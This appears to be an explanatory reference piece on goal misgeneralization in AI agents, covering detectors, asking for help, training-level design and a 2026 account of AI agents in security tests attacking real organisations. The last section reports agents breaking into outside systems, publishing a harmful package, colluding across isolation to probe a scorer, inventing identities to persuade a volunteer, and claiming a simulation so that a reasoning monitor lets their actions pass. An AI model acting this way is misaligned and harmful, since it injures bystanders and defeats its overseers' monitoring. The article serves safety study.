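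This fits the 2024 results better than it may seem, because the random agent that did so well there used the same rule, except that it got help for only one step. The improvement in the highest-probability score is harder to explain from the summary alone, but it probably comes from the new arrangement. The expert can now go all the way back for the coin, so a request at the wall is no longer too late.

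Plaut calls the success of all these methods "moderate" at best. In his plot, the average reward ranges from roughly 8 out of 10 for the unaided agent to roughly 10 for the expert. He also points out that the timing rule works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. The timing rule would not help the delivery robot, which hands the law firm's parcel to the dentist in about the time a correct delivery would take.

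Unfamiliarity scores may still usefully supplement other monitors. MATS, a research programme in AI safety, lists a 2026 project on guard models, which examine a language model's conversations for unsafe behaviour. The researchers combined a guard model with two detectors, one based on the Mahalanobis distance and one on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. This raised the share of failures caught from 39 to 45 percent, a larger gain than they got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

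### An expert who already knows the answer

Trinh and colleagues trained their expert on the test levels. This does not affect the comparison between detectors, because the detectors used only the ordinary levels and all called the same expert. The expert stands in for a person who knows what the designers want, and such people usually exist. However, using this expert makes help look better than it would be in practice. A person couldn't take over for a single step of a fast game, and many agents in a large fleet may need help at once, as Waymo's cars did. The agent also learned nothing from the help it received, so it would keep asking in the same situations.

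Plaut argues that some dependence on people is unavoidable. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear work surface. If a vase is in the way, the training data is consistent with both "breaking it is bad" and "breaking it doesn't matter", so the robot needs information from somewhere else. Constant supervision would provide it but becomes impractical with many robots, so he wants the robot to ask when it is uncertain and act cautiously until it gets an answer.

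### Guarantees for asking a mentor

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this approach is sound only if no mistake is too harmful. They call any irreparable harm a "catastrophe" and look for conditions under which a learning agent can provably avoid one.

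Plaut illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to 0 forever. An agent that learns only by trying can't find out which is which until it's too late. A mentor can solve the problem by demonstrating the right action, but an agent that always asks for help never becomes independent.

The theory therefore tracks two quantities over T steps, the number of requests Q(T) and the regret, which is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. In a companion paper from 2025, Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell proved that an algorithm exists for which

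Regret(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0

as T grows, even if the agent can't undo its mistakes or start again. If requests grew as 10√T, for instance, the agent would ask on 10 percent of the first 10,000 steps, but on only 1 percent of the first million.

The limit on regret also limits the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the agent picks the bad one of the two actions at the start with probability ε. If it does, it loses 1 at every step, so its expected regret over T steps is about εT, or ε per step however long it runs. The guarantee can hold only if ε shrinks towards zero as the planned number of steps grows.

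The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and queries the mentor when its current state is unlike all earlier ones. The proof assumes local generalization, meaning that what the agent learned in one state transfers to similar states, but less reliably as the states become less similar. It also assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut concedes is unrealistic. Finally, it requires an available mentor and standard limits on the complexity of the rule to be learned.

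Two pictures of a blue door that differ only in the name plate are almost identical pixel by pixel, but the robot should deliver at one and not the other, so local generalization fails for them. It could hold if the robot described doors by the names on them, but then the robot would have the information that the blue-door rule ignores. Plaut gives a similar example of spots on X-rays, where a difference of 0.1 millimetres normally matters little but could matter a lot if the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 millimetres. The guarantee therefore assumes the kind of reliable alarm that was missing in CoinRun.

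Liaw and Plaut (2026) proved a related result for agents without a mentor. At each step the agent either follows its learned policy or abstains, which always earns 0. The policy earns a positive reward r in fully familiar situations, and its reward can't fall by more than L for each unit of distance from them. At distance d the reward is therefore at least

r − Ld

which is still positive as long as d is less than r/L. The agent can try its policy a little beyond that distance at limited cost, and learns from the rewards where it should stop. But it has to receive those rewards. A robot that leaves a parcel with a dentist gets no useful feedback unless someone reports the mistake.

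### Telling language models that they may quit

Trinh and colleagues could train an expert for CoinRun, but there is no obvious way to train one for everything a language-model agent might do with a bank account or a door lock. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether such agents would stop on their own when a task looked risky.

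Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 language models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools and their effects. The instructions are well-meant but omit something important, and the simulator creates situations where a careless assumption causes harm. They used three prompts. One was ToolEmu's standard prompt, and another added only that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if, for example, it could not "rule out negative consequences" or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu or the experiment wrote the third prompt. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

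The detailed prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The short prompt raised safety by only 0.17. The models differed a great deal, as these results for the standard and detailed prompts show:

| Model | Safety, standard | Safety, detailed | Helpfulness, standard | Helpfulness, detailed | Tasks quit, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
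| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The small average loss in helpfulness combines a loss of about 0.10 for the six proprietary models with a gain of about 0.04 for the six open-weight ones, most of which rarely quit. Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks and remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues explain that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Claude 4 Sonnet also averaged only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness under the standard prompt, so its score had little room to fall. Helpfulness might fall more on ordinary tasks, where most instructions are harmless and quitting wastes the user's time.

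The experiment doesn't show that quitting itself made the agents safer. The detailed prompt also told them to think about harm, and that instruction alone could explain the improvement. The weaker effect of the short prompt fits this explanation. Plaut acknowledges the problem and plans a comparison with a prompt that mentions safety but not quitting. He also notes that the result comes from a single set of tasks.

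The experiment also did not test for goal misgeneralization. The tasks were ambiguous, but nobody had established that the models were pursuing a wrong goal or that the situations were unlike their training data. A model that hesitates because it doesn't know which Alice Smith should get access to a house may still act without pause when it has confidently misunderstood its job.

### Whether the agent would ask

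All of this seems to assume a cooperative agent. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. This matters most for the quitting prompt, because the agent itself has to decide to stop. It matters less for a separate detector, such as Deep SVDD on raw pictures, which can raise an alarm whatever the agent prefers. The detectors still failed to pick out the misplaced coin in CoinRun, even though the agent wasn't hiding anything.

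Plaut's answer is that asking for help belongs in training and is not meant to catch a misaligned agent after release. He wants designers to build agents that are uncertain about their own objective, which gives them a reason to ask. Suppose an agent believes with probability p, at least one half, that it should reach the wall, and otherwise that it should get the coin. The right choice is worth 10. Going to the wall then has an expected value of 10p, while asking and following the answer is worth 10 − c, where c is the cost of asking. The agent does better by asking if

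c < 10(1 − p).

If p is 0.5, asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking is below 5. If p is 0.99, the penalty has to be below 0.1, so an agent that has become nearly certain of the wrong goal has almost no reason to ask. The ordinary CoinRun levels provide no evidence for either goal over the other, so an agent that started at 0.5 and learned only from them should stay at 0.5. PPO learns a policy without tracking these probabilities. An agent that did track them would also need features that represent the coin, because otherwise it could not consider "get the coin" as a possible goal.

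## Choosing training situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy

An alarm raised when the agent reaches the far wall comes too late, so it would be better for the agent to learn the right goal during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the levels was enough to teach that goal, but the researchers already knew which object to move. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that searches for levels where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior, without anyone having to guess the proxy.

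### Distinguishing levels

In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. This holds when the cheese is in the corner, because the same routes are shortest for both goals. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the maximum reward for the intended goal by more than a set amount C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, since a mouse could go to the corner and stay there. If the cheese is walled off, every policy earns 0 reward for the intended goal, so the level gives no evidence against the proxy goal.

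A level can distinguish the intended goal from one proxy but not from another. Suppose the delivery company repaints the tenants' doors in random colours in its training building. The blue-door rule then fails, but each floor still has only one tenant, so "go to the door with a name plate" earns full reward. To rule out that proxy, the company would need a floor with two tenants.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call an increase from α to β a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", and they focus mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β close to 1. This is a covariate shift, like the moved coin.

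### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the training levels. The alternative uses regret, which in this case means the gap between a policy's reward and the best possible reward in the same level. For a policy π in a level θ,

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward for the intended goal. This supplies a standard of comparison that earlier work lacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues required a misgeneralizing policy to earn low reward but did not formally define "low".

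Suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing and the best possible score in every level is 1. One mouse always heads for the corner, scoring 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on distinguishing ones. Another always heads for the cheese but is slightly slow, and scores 0.99 everywhere. Both average 0.99, so a training method that gets within 0.01 of the best average could produce either. The worst-case regret is 1 for the first mouse and 0.01 for the second. If 99 percent of the levels in use are distinguishing, the first mouse's average loss rises to 0.99, while the second's stays at 0.01.

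Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems that generalise this example. The first assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a training method that achieves an average reward within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets that standard in training but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than βC short of the best reward for the intended goal. Whether training finds such a policy also depends on inductive biases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

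The second theorem concerns training that minimises the highest regret that any mixture of levels Λ could produce:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best average reward in use. A policy that can observe the whole level could be optimal in every level, so the minimum is 0, and a policy within ε of it has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The worst case covers every mixture of levels, including the one in use, so the policy's regret in use is also at most ε.

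This proof doesn't depend on what the proxy goal is, so the guarantee covers proxies nobody has thought of. But reaching the same ε is much harder for worst-case regret than for average reward. An average within 0.01 of the best allows complete failure in one level out of 100, while a worst-case regret of 0.01 allows no serious failure in any level. The theorem describes what a successful search would achieve, but not how to carry one out.

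Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler method, training on the levels that gave the lowest reward. In the corner game, mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese made up about 80 percent of the levels the search stored for most training mixtures, compared with 18 percent of ordinary levels. The mice trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is 0 when even the best policy scores 0.

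### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee applies only to levels the search can choose from, so the developers need a simulator or some other way to train in levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. The reward must also be correct in those levels. If the maze's designers had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, training in the levels the search chose would have reinforced the proxy goal.

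The simple form of the theorem also assumes that the policy can observe everything relevant about a level. Suppose two corridors look identical to the delivery robot because the name plates are too dirty to read, and the parcel belongs at the left door in one and the right door in the other. The robot can only guess, so its worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5. It could then have a regret of 0.5 in every other corridor without raising its worst-case regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how training can stall in this situation, because the search keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further. In the example, the guaranteed limit on the robot's loss in use rises from ε to as much as ε + 0.5.

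An imperfect search weakens the guarantee less. If the search always finds a mixture whose regret is within η of the maximum, the limit becomes ε + η.

### Three games and three training methods

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games on a 13-by-13 grid, adapted from Langosco and colleagues. The first was the corner game. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was the keys-and-chests game, which had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For comparison, they also trained with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

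All the agents learned with PPO, but the researchers used three methods to select their levels:

- Domain randomization draws new levels from a fixed mixture and maximises average reward.
- Prioritized level replay draws from the same mixture, but stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those.
- ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments these edits could multiply a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

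Both regret-based methods require the best possible reward in each level. The researchers either estimated it from the highest reward the agent had earned there or calculated it exactly with a program that solved the level. The exact calculation shows what a better estimate could achieve, but it is seldom possible outside simple games.

With domain randomization, the mice learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless about 10 percent of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough. The mice that failed still did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills.

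All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game at a share of 1 percent, and some did with less. ACCEL with exact calculation did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, even 1 in 100,000. Level replay with estimated rewards was the weakest regret-based method overall. Some of the trained mice also had blind spots, squares where they did not reliably find the cheese.

The dish game is deliberately hard. Six of the nine grids in the mouse's input show the position of the dish, and only one shows the cheese. When a single grid showed the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. The game is therefore a good test of whether a method can overcome a bias towards the proxy, but it isn't evidence that such strong biases are common.

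Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In the dish game with 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, it gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as training continued past 200 million steps. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step, but they still used much less time overall because domain randomization ran for 7.5 times as many steps.

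### Estimating the best possible reward

The regret-based approach did worst in the key game, where ACCEL with estimated rewards performed worse than domain randomization. When a level has few chests, a mouse rarely opens many of them by chance, so the highest reward seen so far can be well below the best possible reward. Suppose a mouse could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and now opens one on average. Ignoring the small penalty for delay, its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0. The search would therefore pass over this level, although the mouse could still learn a lot from it.

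Exact regret is infeasible to compute in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains. One alternative is to train a second agent and compare against its reward. Another is to train a new policy for each level, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires a lot of computation when learning takes many steps.

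*Dreaming in Code* instead selects levels by "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time and 0 for one it always or never solves. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* objects that this assigns 0 to difficult but solvable levels that the agent currently always fails. The objection seems especially serious for goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always runs to the corner fails every level where the cheese is off its route, so learnability gives no priority to the levels that would correct it.

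### Complete, relevant, accurate and balanced data

Safety engineers choose training situations by setting requirements for the data, and Hodge and colleagues list four. The data should be complete (it covers the intended operational design domain), relevant (it contains nothing out of distribution), accurate (collection and processing have not introduced unintended shifts), and balanced (it has suitable proportions between and within classes).

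Data that meets all four requirements may or may not separate the intended goal from a proxy, depending on how "complete" is defined. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), the source of the York list, includes combinations of features in its definition. Its example of an incomplete data set is a collection of animal pictures with an inappropriate correlation between the animal and the background. By this definition, the delivery robot's training data is incomplete because the right door is always blue. But the paper lists measuring completeness across the operational domain as an open challenge.

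In practice, engineers check the features they have listed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which sets out the procedure SMIRK's team followed, gives the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, there are

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations. A systematic check might reveal, for instance, that the data contains no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

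Suppose the delivery company lists six times of day, ten floors and four levels of crowding, which makes 240 combinations. It collects correctly labelled pictures for every combination, in equal numbers for each tenant, all from the kind of building it has promised to serve. The data passes all four checks as engineers would normally apply them, even though every tenant's door is blue. Adding five door colours to the list would make 1,200 combinations, 960 of which have no pictures. The check therefore exposes the problem only if someone thinks to include door colour.

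The relevance requirement can exclude the pictures the robot needs. If the company promises deliveries only in buildings with blue doors, pictures of green doors are out of distribution and, by the York definition, don't belong in the training data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* is more flexible, and notes that adding examples that are very unlikely to occur in use can make a data set more relevant.

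Coverage can also be insufficient when the list of features includes the important one. In the corner game, domain randomization used about 1.6 million training levels. When 1 percent of them were distinguishing, about 16,000 had the cheese at a random position, an average of more than 90 for each square of the grid. A coverage check on cheese position would have found no gaps, but the mouse still learned to go to the corner. A check for balance would have shown that the cheese was in the corner in nearly every level.

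The AMLAS guidance acknowledges that data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. It also calls for a separate team to collect verification data, with the aim of finding realistic ways to make the model fail. This is similar to the search for high regret, except that people do the searching. However, the guidance keeps the verification data hidden from developers so that they can't fit the model to those examples, whereas the regret-based methods train on the failures they find.

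### Producing the separating situation

Giving more weight to distinguishing situations helps only if the training distribution already contains some. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) has this limitation because it applies minimax regret only to cases where the test distribution is a reweighted version of the training distribution. Level replay has the same limitation because it can store only levels drawn from the original mixture.

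ACCEL can overcome this limit if its edits can create distinguishing levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave ACCEL an edit that moves the cheese to a random square, it prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. But the researchers had to write that edit.

If the delivery company has a simulator that can repaint doors and add tenants, the search can use the robot's regret to find its failures, even if nobody suspects that colour matters. This is an advantage over a coverage check. If no distinguishing situation is available before use, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other approaches may be necessary, such as the requests for expert help that Trinh and colleagues studied.

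Abdel Sadek and colleagues also expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding or creating rare situations with high regret. That would improve the search, but someone would still have to reward the right behaviour in the situations it finds. In the code-checking example from Friedl and colleagues, a capable search might well produce a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer would then label the code correct and reward the wrong rule.

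## AI agents that acted on real organizations during tests in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had intended the tests to run on closed networks, where an agent could attack everything within reach without harming anyone, but a configuration error had connected those networks to the internet. The error created the kind of situation that a search for high regret is designed to find, in which an agent trying to do the exercise would behave differently from one trying to win it by any available route.

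### The exercise and the open connection

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, a common format in security training. The model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models had received their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products, because the aim was to measure what they could do.

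Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in the exercise had internet access without either company knowing. Anthropic found out only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents had broken out of a test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found the three cases among 141,006 runs. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The article relies on Anthropic's statement, so most of what outsiders know comes from the company that made the models.

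In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a fourth breach that the first search had missed. It dated from January, although the company had said in July that the earliest was in April. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In three of the four cases, the model turned to outside systems only after the intended approach had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its assigned target for most of its run without finding the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked that instead, as it did in three other runs of the same exercise. An internal research model lost its target when the exercise machine shut down after 24 hours, and went on to attack neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers. In the January case, an early version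 of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then broke into someone else's machine. In the fourth case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

### What the models took the network to be

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. It withdrew this claim in a September reassessment because the claim was based on what the models said they believed. By then, its researchers had also tested the models by taking a recorded run, changing a detail at some point, and letting the model continue from there many times.

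Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from its run, without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1 percent of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the copies were answering a direct question and had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access. But edited versions of the run suggest that the model's stated belief had little effect on its actions. When stronger signs of a real network were added just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. An explicit statement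 that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing by the original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it then looked for a simulated way to publish.

In answers to questions inserted into its run, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real 89 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the time it also claimed to have authorisation. In the unedited continuations, it acted against the company's site 69 percent of the time. A record showing that the business was years old hardly changed this rate (67 percent). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading the site. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

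The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica, as it did in 75 percent of replays. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which Anthropic cited in July as a hopeful sign about newer models. But in replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, about half of runs would stop within 120 actions. If the chances are strongly correlated, a run that doesn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

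### The agents at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and data, seem to have understood their situation better. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve because of an unnoticed flaw in the benchmark.

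METR concluded that the agents joined the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

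The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are unreliable because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused.

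In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the rule-breaking, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. It has not determined when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

### How the companies and investigators classify the events

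Anthropic changed its classification of the breaches over the summer. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. The September reassessment calls the second problem recklessness. It describes the models' actions as misaligned and more severe than anything in Anthropic's earlier reports, but not as a new kind of misalignment, because it found no goal beyond the assigned task.

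AISI's first explanation is the agents' persistence, and it treats their deception as a by-product of trying to finish a difficult task. It also blames its own monitoring and its decision to leave internet access open. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also points to gaps in monitoring and containment. METR calls the Hugging Face attack a misalignment incident, but its investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

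These classifications don't use the term goal misgeneralization, so its application to the events is this reference's own. It competes with two other readings:

| Reading | What went wrong | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored boundary | The system left the conditions the test was designed for, and nobody was watching for that | The same agents do no harm on a sealed network |
| Goal misgeneralization | Training taught the agent to get the flag by any route, which is harmless only on a sealed network | The agent continues when it knows a target is real and forbidden, though training never rewarded this |
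| False belief or flawed scoring | The agent misjudged its situation, or a score rewarded the wrong thing | The agent stops once it knows the facts, or the training records show reward for breaking rules |

The boundary reading best explains how the harm reached outsiders. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened on properly isolated networks, and it admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. But this reading doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 and the research model reacted so differently to evidence that a target was real. It also fits the other two cases less well. AISI's test conditions included internet access, so its agents didn't leave those conditions by going online. OpenAI's agents broke out through a software vulnerability, so the boundary failed partly because of the behaviour that needs explaining.

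### Applying the DeepMind definition

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a system in a new setting could achieve the intended goal but behaves in a way that is consistent only with some other goal. For the Claude models, the intended goal was presumably to find the flag within the exercise and to stop if that proved impossible. A plausible proxy goal is to find the flag wherever it is. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on a sealed network with a solvable task.

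It is hard to establish whether the setting was new. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope, but the definition concerns training, not testing. Some of Mythos 5's training tasks were also unsolvable because of defects. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying it was in a simulation. The live internet may have been a new place for it to act, but it had already used this justification in training.

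The models easily meet the capability condition, because rewording a prompt counts as light tuning and small additions produced the intended behaviour. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays. This fell to 40 percent if the model had taken three further turns since the reminder, so it could behave as intended but didn't reliably continue to. Opus 4.7 never touched the real company after being explicitly told not to.

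The dispute is about the last condition. Opus 4.7 responded to information about permission but ignored information about whether the target was real, which is consistent with the intended goal plus a careless assumption that whatever it could reach was part of the exercise. An agent pursuing only the flag should have ignored the prohibition too. Mythos 5 fits pursuit of the proxy better, since it continued at the same rate while acknowledging that the target might be real. Yet it mostly stopped after an unambiguous statement, which an agent pursuing only the flag would not have done. The OpenAI agents fit a wrong goal better than either, because they recognized that the attack was outside their task. They may have been pursuing a high score, though, and if so it matters a great deal whether training had rewarded high scores obtained by cheating.

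The models' mistakes tended to favour continuing the task, which weakens the false-belief reading because it treats the belief as an innocent mistake. A separate copy of the research model judged that 66 percent of the evidence about the network favoured a real internet, while the model itself had labelled only 31 percent that way during its run. An agent that tends to adopt whatever belief lets it finish the task will behave much like one that puts the task first, and Shah and colleagues' definition can't separate the two because it is based on behaviour. Anthropic's tools for reading the models' internal activity gave only weak hints that the models' statements were more confident than their internal state.

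Training records could provide more evidence on whether the cause was goal misgeneralization or flawed scoring. Shah and colleagues reserve the first term for cases in which the training feedback was correct, and Anthropic has reason to doubt that all of its feedback was. In April it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its training mix for defects, including ways to earn reward by cheating. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight production models did. This supports flawed scoring as a possible cause. However, the rate of biased reasoning would be expected to rise during Mythos 5's training if the rewards had directly encouraged it, and it did not. Anthropic has found no single root cause. It is still not known whether episodes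 in which the model broke a rule earned more reward than those in which it gave up.

The answer also depends on what the models do from the start of a run when they are sure that a target is real and off limits. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside its stated scope, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had said that the systems or the people were fake. It was right, so the result can't show whether it would have stopped if they had been real. Researchers can't ethically run the exercise on real victims, so the best evidence is the small number of accidents like these.

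The prompt's wording made the question harder to settle. "You have no internet access" describes the model's environment but gives the model no rule to follow if it discovers that the statement is false. Anthropic now asks its partners to write instructions instead, such as "You should not access the internet". A mistaken belief about its surroundings would be a much weaker excuse for a model that broke such an instruction.

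### Whether a detector would have raised the alarm

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have had trouble with these networks, because security exercises imitate real systems. A login page with a weak password can look the same in an exercise as on a stranger's server, though the agent should break into the first and leave the second alone. If the input is the page alone, this is concept shift, and an unfamiliarity score cannot detect it. Real websites may even be more familiar to a language model than invented ones, because much of its training text comes from the internet.

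Judging by the 79 percent figure, the evidence was available for a different kind of monitor. A classifier that distinguishes real systems from simulated ones might have worked, but engineers would need to know how often it mistakes simulated output for real output. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its run, so a 1 percent error rate would produce about 19 false alarms in a sealed exercise of that length.

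Anthropic also ran several existing monitors on the recorded incidents. One monitor, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1 percent of what Mythos 5 did because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The filters in Anthropic's products would have blocked all three main incidents, but they react to the exercise's instructions, so they would also have blocked a properly sealed test.

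The connection was a much simpler signal than anything on the screen, because an alarm that goes off whenever a supposedly sealed machine contacts a public address doesn't depend on how familiar the address looks or what the model believes about it. Anthropic has since added a real-time check that blocks unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. At AISI, an alarm for every public connection would have gone off constantly, because the agents were allowed to download tools. General security monitoring there detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had by then been going on for three days.

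A fallback would also have helped. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to end a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times in the original run, but a configuration error had disabled the quit command.
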